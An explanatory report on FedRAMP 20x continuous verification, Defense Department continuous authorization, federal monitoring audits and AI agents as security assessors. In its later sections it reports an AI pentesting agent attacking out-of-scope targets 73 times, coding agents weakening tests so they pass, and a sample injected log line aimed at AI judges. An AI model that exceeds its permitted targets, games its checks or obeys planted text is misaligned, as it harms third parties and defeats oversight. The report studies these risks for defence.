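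FedRAMP moved the mandatory date for these vulnerability rules from June 1, 2027 to December 7, 2026, for both existing and new services. The change followed a June 10, 2026 order from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that federal agencies prioritize security updates by risk. FedRAMP (2026) concluded that the old monthly scans could not give agencies enough assurance under that order. Providers that are not ready can keep their certification under a corrective action plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification.

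### Evidence of implementation and effectiveness

The Consolidated Rules require providers to give assessors evidence that a control is implemented and evidence that it is effective. For a firewall, for example, FedRAMP would prefer the provider to show implementation by letting the assessor see how it deploys the firewall's rules from a controlled source. The provider can show effectiveness with counts of blocked and permitted connections.

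Those counts are weaker evidence than a deliberate test because they show only what happened to the traffic that arrived. A port that nobody tried to reach that week does not appear in them. Likewise, a prompt filter's record of blocked requests does not include the attacks it missed.

The ban on static evidence is softer than in the pilot, where it was a separate rule. The rules now require assessors to verify and validate the measures, and under an attached note they must do so at a technical level and not "simply review documentation or screenshots". The intention seems the same, but the note omits configuration dumps, which the pilot rule mentioned.

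Providers in Classes B, C and D must still have an independent assessment every year, even with frequent automated checks. On the 20x route, this assessment must cover all the Key Security Indicators each year, whereas under Rev5 some items can wait three years. The assessor may use representative samples where the provider does, though FedRAMP says that many automated services no longer need to sample. Only Class A providers can skip the yearly assessment, because they rely on another recent assessment.

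### The Security Decision Record

The Security Decision Record replaces the system security plan on both routes. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires a human-readable version of the record and a version in JSON, a common text format for data. FedRAMP publishes its own templates for the JSON files, so a provider would have to convert any results it stores in OSCAL.

For each indicator, a 20x provider summarizes:

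- the measures that demonstrate the indicator and what they aim to achieve
- how often any repeated measure runs
- how the provider knows that the measures and their automation are sufficient
- how it knows that the measures work and that the results are accurate

The record also includes the independent assessor's findings for each rule and the provider's response, so an agency can read a claim next to the assessor's opinion of it. FedRAMP no longer requires a separate assessment report.

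A Class B provider must summarize each metric for the past 30 days and for up to a year. A Class C provider must also supply all its daily data for up to a year. That history shows whether a control failed once or kept failing, which a yearly assessment rarely does. A new service may have no history, so FedRAMP accepts working mechanisms and a commitment to collect the data.

Rev5 providers write a different version of the record, with an entry for each control. This version must state the value of every organization-defined parameter, so an agency can see, for example, whether a provider included its model's weights in the information it protects under SI-7.

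Every three months, providers also publish an Ongoing Certification Report that summarizes changes to the certification data, planned changes, accepted vulnerabilities, major ("transformative") changes to the service, and any reportable incidents. The list does not include new model versions. A provider that considers a new version a minor change could leave it out of the report, even if the agency's own tests show that the model now sorts claims differently. The agency should therefore keep the contract term that requires notice of model changes.

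### Classes and start dates

Class A lets a provider qualify quickly if it has completed another accepted assessment in the past 12 months, such as a SOC 2 Type II audit, which examines a company's controls over a period of time. The provider has to address only seven of the 46 indicators, and Validating Resource Integrity is not one of them. A Class A certificate therefore gives an agency no particular reason to believe that the provider checks its weights for tampering.

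For Classes B to D, an application must include an independent assessment from the previous three months and a package that the provider has verified and validated within the previous seven days. An assessor can refresh an older assessment, if it is no more than nine months old, by reviewing what has changed since.

The rules take effect at different times for new and existing certifications. The table uses FedRAMP's published timetable for 20x and the dates in the individual rules for Rev5.

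| Rules | New 20x | Existing 20x | New Rev5 | Existing Rev5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection, including the check intervals | December 7, 2026 | December 7, 2026 | December 7, 2026 | December 7, 2026 |
| Independent assessment | July 4, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Security Decision Record | July 4, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 1, 2027 |

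For the last two rows, an existing provider has until its first independent assessment after the date shown, so some services will keep their old plans well into 2027 or beyond.

Rev5 may end soon. On December 1, 2026, FedRAMP announced initiatives to close out all remaining Rev5 certifications during the next phase of 20x. In that phase, FedRAMP also has to develop the rules for 20x Class D, which is meant for systems whose failure could cause catastrophic harm, including loss of life.

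FedRAMP's September proposal, *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, would allow a Class D service to use only outside services that have at least a Class B certification. If a company's Class D product sent requests to another developer's model, that developer would need a certification too. FedRAMP has since changed its plans for Phase 4, so the final requirements may differ.

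The same proposal shows that an AI developer cannot yet use 20x for a model it serves from its own machines, a limit that affects large developers. FedRAMP has so far designed the route for services that run on another company's certified infrastructure. It plans to add rules for providers with their own data centers in 2027.

### Which AI services have a certification

Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, was the first company to earn a 20x Class C certification under the Consolidated Rules. EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) dates this status to October 28, 2026. An older copy of the listing, FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, shows that the product had held a Class B certification since February.

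Perplexity earned the new certification about six weeks before December 7, when the three-day interval becomes mandatory. Providers have been able to adopt the vulnerability rules voluntarily since July 4. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, describes Perplexity as fully compliant with the new rules. The certification lets the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture use the service.

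OpenAI's ChatGPT has a Class C certification and Google's Gemini for Government has a Class B one, but both certifications come from FedRAMP's 20x pilots. FedRAMP gave ChatGPT priority in September 2025. According to FedRAMP, ChatGPT's enterprise version offered the required data protection and more than five large agencies wanted it. Since October 21, 2026, FedRAMP's public marketplace has labeled pilot certifications separately from full ones, so an agency can see which rules a provider has met.

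Will counted seven full Class A certifications in early November and no full certifications in Class B or D. Nearly 100 products had begun the 20x process, including one from Anthropic. So Perplexity was the only AI company with a full certification above the entry level, and one company is too few to judge how well the new rules suit AI. FedRAMP says that agencies already use the pilot products widely but that it lacks the data to show this.

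### Weights, training data and prompts

None of the 46 indicators names model weights, training data or prompts. The word "training" appears only in connection with employees. The indicators are general enough to cover some parts of an AI system, but the provider has to decide whether they apply to those parts.

**Weights** are the easiest case to bring into scope. FedRAMP's scope includes any resource likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an agency's data, and a supplier could hardly argue that the model that processes this data has no such effect. Once the weights are in scope, FedRAMP recommends applying every indicator to them, including Validating Resource Integrity. But an assessor unfamiliar with AI systems might accept a list of servers and software packages without asking where the weights are.

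**Training data** is less certain to be covered. If a supplier trained its model a year before any agency used it, the dataset may sit in a separate system that never touches federal data, but poisoned examples could still affect the answers agencies receive. The supply chain indicators call for providers to identify and reduce risks from outside sources. A careful provider could include its datasets there, though the indicators do not require it.

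Prompts that an agency sends probably count as federal customer data, so the indicator on encrypting information would cover protecting them from theft, but it doesn't address attacks made through prompts. FedRAMP relates three indicators to SI-10, the control for checking inputs, but these concern network traffic, the attack surface and secure software development. No indicator relates to SI-15, the control for checking outputs. A provider could have excellent results on all 46 indicators without measuring how many hidden instructions its filter catches.

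The indicators suit cloud services in general and give an agency useful evidence about the accounts, networks and software around a model. The claims agency would still have to ask its supplier how it applies the indicators to the model's weights, and run its own test attacks on the complete system.

### Continuous authorization at the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which also uses the name Department of War, authorizes its own systems and has a different approach to continuous verification. In a February 2022 memo, its chief information security officer described continuous authorization to operate (cATO) and argued that the department's programs focused on getting authorized and did too little monitoring afterward.

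A system has to have an ordinary authorization before it can move to a continuous one. The officials responsible for it must then demonstrate three abilities:

1. They can monitor the system's controls continuously and see its security status at any time.
2. They can defend the system actively, which means responding to attacks in real time.
3. They build the software according to an approved DevSecOps design, in which automated security tests run as part of development.

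The third condition has no direct equivalent among FedRAMP's classes. It shifts some trust from the finished software to the process that produces it. If the process is sound, a team can release updates without seeking a new authorization for each one.

Monitoring then continues for as long as the authorization lasts. Ideally, the results for all controls feed a dashboard for the authorizing official. Automated checks should report as close to real time as feasible, while manual checks follow a slower schedule. The authorization has no fixed expiry date, but the official can withdraw it if the risk becomes unacceptable. FedRAMP sets a limit of three or seven days for machine checks, whereas the memo leaves the interval to the people who run and authorize each system.

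In September 2025, the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a broader replacement for its existing risk process, which it criticized for relying on static checklists and manual work. The construct's five phases are design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring begins in the onboard phase, when a system enters use, and is supported by dashboards and alerts during operations. The construct also has ten principles, including automation, a focus on critical controls, and reuse of other organizations' assessments. The announcement gave no intervals or pass marks that an assessor could apply.

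Continuous authorization could suit AI systems that change often. If the claims model belonged to the Defense Department, its monthly retraining could run through an approved pipeline that hashes the new weights, scans the libraries and repeats the test attacks before release. The pipeline would need the test attacks because a DevSecOps design for ordinary software looks for flaws in code, and a retrained model can behave worse even when no code has changed.

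Neither the memo nor the 2025 announcement sets entry conditions specific to AI. The department has published separate guidance on tailoring its risk process to AI. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 also requires it to write an AI security policy that covers threats such as model tampering and prompt injection. A program office that wants continuous authorization for a model has to combine these documents itself and persuade its authorizing official that the tests are adequate.

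## Does continuous verification find failures that periodic assessment misses?

Frequent checks find many failures that a yearly assessment would miss or find months late, but they find only the kinds of failure that someone has written a test for. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much sooner frequent checks can find a failure.

### How long a control stays broken

Suppose a control fails at random, at a rate of λ failures a year while it is working. Someone checks it every *T* years, and each check finds and repairs any failure. A control that works just after a check is still working *t* years later with probability e^(−λ*t*). Averaging that probability over the whole interval gives the share of time the control works, and the rest is time in failure:

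*share of time in failure* = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*)

The table gives the results for a control that fails twice a year.

| Time between checks | Share of time in failure | Days in failure per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 57% | 207 |
| Three months | 21% | 78 |
| One month | 7.9% | 29 |
| One week | 1.9% | 7 |
| Three days | 0.8% | 3 |

In the model, a failure lasts until a check finds it, but some real failures end earlier. If an administrator opens a firewall port for a contractor and closes it 10 days later, a yearly assessment on a random date has about a 3% chance of falling within those 10 days. A check every three days would find the open port at least three times. A team that knows the date of its yearly assessment can also fix failures just beforehand, which is much harder to do every three days.

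The model also omits repair time. If the team takes 30 days to repair each failure after finding it, a control that fails twice a year is broken about 15% of the time with checks every three days and about 14% with hourly checks. The team would therefore gain far more from repairing failures faster than from checking more often.

### Faults that a test misses

Real checks can miss a failure. If each one independently catches it with probability *p*, the first check comes *T*/2 after the failure on average, and the organization then needs another 1/*p* − 1 checks on average:

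*mean delay* = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

A check that runs every three days and catches a failure half the time will find it an average of 4.5 days after it occurs. If the check caught the failure only 1.6% of the time, the average delay would be about six months, the same as for a yearly check that never misses. A weak test can therefore be useful if it runs often and its misses are random, for example because it examines a different sample of servers each time.

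But if a test cannot detect a fault, *p* is zero and the delay has no limit. For example, a hash check cannot detect poisoned training data, even if it runs 122 times a year.

Suppose the agency that sorts benefit claims tests a control every three days, and the first check after a failure detects 80% of failures, while the other 20% are undetectable by these checks. If a yearly assessment finds everything the checks miss, a control that fails twice a year is broken about 18% of the time. Running the checks every hour would barely change this, because nearly all of that time comes from failures the checks can't detect. A second assessment each year would reduce it to about 10%.

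### What assessors add

Assessors can look for faults that scripts miss because they can question a system's design as well as check that the system follows it. For example, if the security plan says two services should share an account, a script can confirm that they do, but an assessor can also ask why they share one.

Independence is another advantage, and frequent checks do not automatically provide it. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General hired the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen to audit 24 systems. According to the resulting report, *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), people who were not independent of the systems they support carried out VA's self-assessments for continuous monitoring. VA also had an independent group, but it could assess only a small portion of the systems up for authorization each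 year.

In a penetration test, a person with permission attacks the system and tries to combine small weaknesses into a serious one. The results depend heavily on who does it. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 testers identical copies of a network and eight hours each to attack it. The 20 who worked without AI had a median of two findings, and only three of them found a weakness on a machine inside the internal network. Yet one of the 20 had the highest score of all 40 testers, based on the number and severity of findings. An agency that hires one tester a year could get either kind of result, so a real yearly assessment is far from the perfect check in the first formula.

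### What each side concedes

VA rejected all 19 of the audit's recommendations, arguing that a scan at one point in time is a poor measure of how well it manages vulnerabilities continuously. The auditors conceded that their scans cannot show how long a vulnerability has been on the network. But they had found vulnerabilities that had long been public, including some that attackers were known to have exploited. A single scan can therefore show that a continuous program is failing, even though it cannot measure how quickly the program usually works.

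VA acknowledged that it could apply its change and configuration rules more consistently across systems. The auditors accepted that VA need not assess every control on every system equally thoroughly, but said they had seen no evidence that the independent group focused its work based on risk.

The audit's timing supports VA's complaint. The auditors finished their fieldwork on October 30, 2025, and the report came out on July 27, 2026. By then VA was citing tools it had not used in the audited year, and the auditors could not evaluate them. The auditors also warn against projecting their results to later periods.

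Teuscher (2025) led several submissions to the first FedRAMP 20x pilot and draws on that experience in *Automating the RMF* to argue for frequent checks. A security plan under the older Rev5 route often has 800 to 1,000 pages or more, and may not match the system by the time an official reads it. Automated evidence from the development process stays closer to the system's actual state. However, the paper does not report how many failures the new checks found that the old ones missed. Teuscher had also worked for a vendor of compliance software. The paper acknowledges that some indicators still needed manual checks at a single point in time. FedRAMP also kept a yearly independent assessment for most providers.

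### What audits of federal monitoring found

The largest test of these ideas in the US government is the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) program, which the Department of Homeland Security began in 2012. Its tools collect data about the devices, users and settings on agencies' networks, compare the data with the expected values and send the results to dashboards. For its 2025 report *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed 23 civilian agencies about CDM.

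Officials at 22 of the 23 agencies said the program had helped reduce their exposure to attack, and 14 said it had improved their response to incidents. GAO concluded that the program was meeting its goals in both areas. However, the evidence is mostly officials' opinions, and the audit does not compare the number of incidents before and after an agency adopted the tools.

The survey also found many problems with the data:

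- Twenty agencies had trouble with data quality or with combining data from different sources.
- Sixteen had problems with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices.
- Seven had to correct data by hand before using it in their yearly security reports. Three of these had to do so every time.
- Twenty-one had not fully implemented the parts of the program that cover network security and data protection.

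These problems date back to at least 2020, when GAO found that none of the three agencies it reviewed had effectively implemented all the program's key requirements for managing devices. The department still had not finished fixing them by May 2026, when GAO listed all four of its 2025 recommendations as open, including one on data quality.

GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026), a newer audit, examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found full continuous monitoring for only three of the eight systems. Most of the agencies believed they were monitoring their systems continuously but could not fully prove it. The State Department could not show that it had reviewed one provider's monitoring reports. VA had no evidence that it collected or reviewed audit logs for either of its systems, and the Small Business Administration (SBA) could not produce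 a vulnerability scan for either of its systems.

The eight systems in the audit are too few to represent the government as a whole, and missing evidence does not prove that nobody did the work. But an official cannot rely on checks that left no record. GAO lists all 12 of the audit's recommendations as open.

The auditors found similar gaps in coverage at VA. The department had assigned about 95% of its network to a known system, but many of the unassigned devices were servers with important functions. Its log-analysis tools did not receive data from every critical system, and it did not thoroughly scan everything on its network.

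In the VA audit, 17 of the previous year's 23 recommendations remained open, in the same or modified form. The auditors had found the problems, but VA had not fixed them to the auditors' satisfaction. The formula assumes that each check leads to a repair, and that assumption can fail for yearly assessments too.

SBA also did poorly on monitoring in its own yearly audit. FedScoop reports that the agency's inspector general rated its continuous monitoring at level 2 for fiscal 2025, meaning it had policies but did not follow them consistently. The same audit rated SBA's incident response "optimized," the highest level. These ratings describe how mature a process is, so they cannot show whether weak monitoring led to more incidents.

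### Do frequent checks prevent incidents?

No study appears to have compared the number or length of security incidents at organizations that check their controls every few days with those at organizations that assess them yearly. The claim that frequent checks lead to fewer incidents therefore rests on the arithmetic and on the opinions of people who run continuous verification programs.

*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) comes closest to answering this question. It compares incidents at organizations in several sectors in the six months before and after they changed their controls, including changes to how many devices they registered and how much activity they logged. Incidents became less common, and staff handled the remaining ones faster. Incidents fell by only 4–9% at four financial organizations, possibly because they already had stricter controls.

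A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. For example, an organization may seek help after an unusually bad six months, and the next six would probably be better anyway. The organizations also changed the controls themselves, so the study does not isolate the effect of checking the same controls more often.

Future studies will also have to account for the fact that better monitoring can increase the number of *recorded* incidents. An organization that finds five intrusions after installing new tools may have had ten the year before and noticed only two. Researchers could avoid some of this bias by measuring how long each intrusion lasted, or by planting harmless faults and timing how long each organization takes to find them.

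### AI agents as assessors

AI agents could combine the two approaches by doing some of an assessor's work every week instead of every year. They can already do parts of that work well. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) describes a system that reads an organization's written policies and judges whether they cover each of 1,007 SP 800-53 controls fully, partly or not at all. With the best of the eight models tested, all now old, its judgments matched those of human experts on 91% of controls at one organization and 85% at another.

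That still means about 94 wrong labels at the first organization and 152 at the second. The same model was right only 55% and 52% of the time when it received the policies without a separate step to pick out relevant passages. The system also judges only documents, and as Saha and Shukla note, a policy can describe a practice well even if nobody follows it.

Running an agent several times does not remove all its errors. On the accounting tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 met every requirement in 69% of attempts. It passed all eight attempts on 44% of tasks, compared with about 5% if every task had the same 69% chance of success on each attempt. Its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, much like the faults that a script cannot detect, so an organization that reruns the agent every three days may keep getting the same wrong answer.

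Some errors are easy to prevent by having ordinary software do the arithmetic. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), three models each tried 18 times to calculate a security score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 succeeded every time, while the older GPT-4o succeeded 11 times. In one of its failures, GPT-4o worked out the components correctly but combined them wrongly, and reported 34.84 instead of 56.84.

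*AgentStripes* (2026), a method for rating AI agents, divides the work between fixed programs and AI judges. The programs read every file and set limits on the ratings the judges can give. For instance, if the programs find a secret key stored in the code, no judge can give the agent a high rating for protecting secrets. The judges must abstain if the evidence could be in a file they have not seen. Ordinary arithmetic then produces the final result.

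The judges also have instructions to treat the text they read as evidence and never as commands. An attacker who knows that an agent will read a log could write "this server has passed all checks" into it. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) raises this concern because many security agents work with untrusted code and logs that attackers control. It also finds that few studies compare such agents directly with people.

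Yu and colleagues' experiment is one of the few that do. In it, 20 people worked without AI, 20 could use a coding agent, and the agent worked alone in one run.

| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

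The agent produced more findings than the average person in either group, but none of its findings was on the internal network. People using AI reached the internal network much more often, partly by redirecting the agent when it was stuck. As a group, they found 58 weaknesses that the people without AI missed. The people without AI found 16 that the other group missed, including 11 of high or critical severity, so an organization that replaced all its unaided testers could miss some important weaknesses.

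The out-of-bounds attacks are a serious problem for a federal agency, whose network may connect to systems it has no permission to test. People with AI made a total of 505 such attempts, and people without it made eight. An agency that lets an AI agent attack its systems every week should block the agent's access to all other systems, since written instructions evidently are not enough to keep it in bounds. The experiment used only one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and a stronger model might get further into the network or follow the limits it is given more closely.

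AI tools that assess other systems also need to be assessed. The system that Lupo and colleagues described in September 2026 organizes its evidence about RepoAudit, the AI bug-finding tool, as a tree. The top of the tree is the claim an organization wants to rely on, such as that the tool is fit to approve code changes. The middle contains the objectives that support the claim, and the bottom contains individual tests. Each test's score is the average of its results, and each higher score is a weighted average of the scores beneath it.

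An average can hide a serious failure, so the system keeps the verdict separate from the score. If a mandatory test fails, the verdict is "fail" even if the average is high. Lupo and colleagues tested this with RepoAudit's results on a small benchmark for one type of bug. Applying a stricter policy to the same evidence correctly changed the verdict from "pass with exceptions" to "fail".

But they did not measure how many bugs RepoAudit found or missed, and they did not compare their system with a manual audit. Their results therefore do not show whether the AI assessor is accurate.

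### The incentive to write easy tests

An organization that writes its own tests has a reason to write ones it will pass. For example, a supplier may have to show that it checks its model's weights. A strict test compares every file with its approved hash, while an easy one only confirms that the hashing software is installed. Both can appear on a dashboard as "integrity check: pass", but the easy one will almost never fail. Tests can become easy without any dishonesty, because engineers who want fewer alarms may loosen them one at a time, each for a reason that sounds sensible.

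Organizations that ask AI to write their checks can have the same problem. For *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, two AI judges examined every run for tricks such as weakening an existing test or adding one that passes whatever the code does. Five of the seven agents did this at rates of 1.5% or less, but Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 did it more often. The tasks were not about security, but an agent could just as easily write a security test that always passes.

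Planted faults can reveal weak tests. An independent team could place 20 harmless faults in a system without telling the people who run the checks. If the checks find 15, the estimate of *p* for faults of those kinds is 75%. The team should vary the faults each time, since developers could otherwise write tests only for the known ones.

Agencies also influence the tests by how they react to failures. Teuscher argues that the aim of FedRAMP 20x is an accurate risk assessment, not a perfect score. If an agency drops a supplier whenever a check fails, other suppliers will learn to write checks that do not fail. Periodic assessment also has a conflict of interest, because a cloud provider usually chooses and pays its assessor.

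### Alerts and cost

Finding failures faster helps only if people can deal with the results. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many alarms when an organization runs hundreds of tests. Suppose staff can investigate 10 alarms a day but 12 arrive. After 30 days, 60 alarms are uninvestigated, and a new one waits about six days for attention, even if the tests run every hour.

The VA auditors suggested that the department may be removing vulnerabilities faster than it updates the standard software images it installs on new machines. Each new machine could then bring back a flaw that staff had already fixed elsewhere. Updating the image would prevent this, whereas more frequent scans would only detect the flaw each time it returned.

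The cost of monitoring varies widely. GAO had earlier estimated that the CDM program would cost about $10 billion through 2031. Homeland Security pays for the initial installation, but agencies must pay to keep the tools running, and 13 of the 23 that GAO surveyed cited rising costs. By contrast, Teuscher's pilot submission needed only one or two full-time engineers, helped by AI tools and evidence from earlier audits.

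AI agents could make penetration tests cheap enough to repeat often. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), the cheaper version of an agent called ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour to run. The study puts a US penetration tester's average pay at $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. Running an eight-hour test with ARTEMIS every week would cost about $7,600 a year, not counting pay for the staff who review its findings. But the agent could move on too soon. After reporting a lesser flaw in one product, it missed a more serious one that would have let an attacker run code there.

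A rough formula can help an organization decide how often to run each check. If a check costs *c*, and a control that stays broken for a whole year would cause harm worth *D*, the yearly cost is about *c*/*T* for the checks plus λ*TD*/2 for the failures. The total is lowest when:

*T* = √(2*c*/(λ*D*))

For a control that fails twice a year and causes $1,000 of harm for each day it is broken, the best interval is about 85 days if a manual assessment costs $20,000, and about two days if an automated check costs $10. If false alarms add an average of $40 in staff time to each automated check, the best interval rises to about four days. The formula leaves out the cost of building the check, and few organizations know their failure rate or the harm per day precisely. Because of the square root, though, overestimating the harm fourfold only halves the interval.
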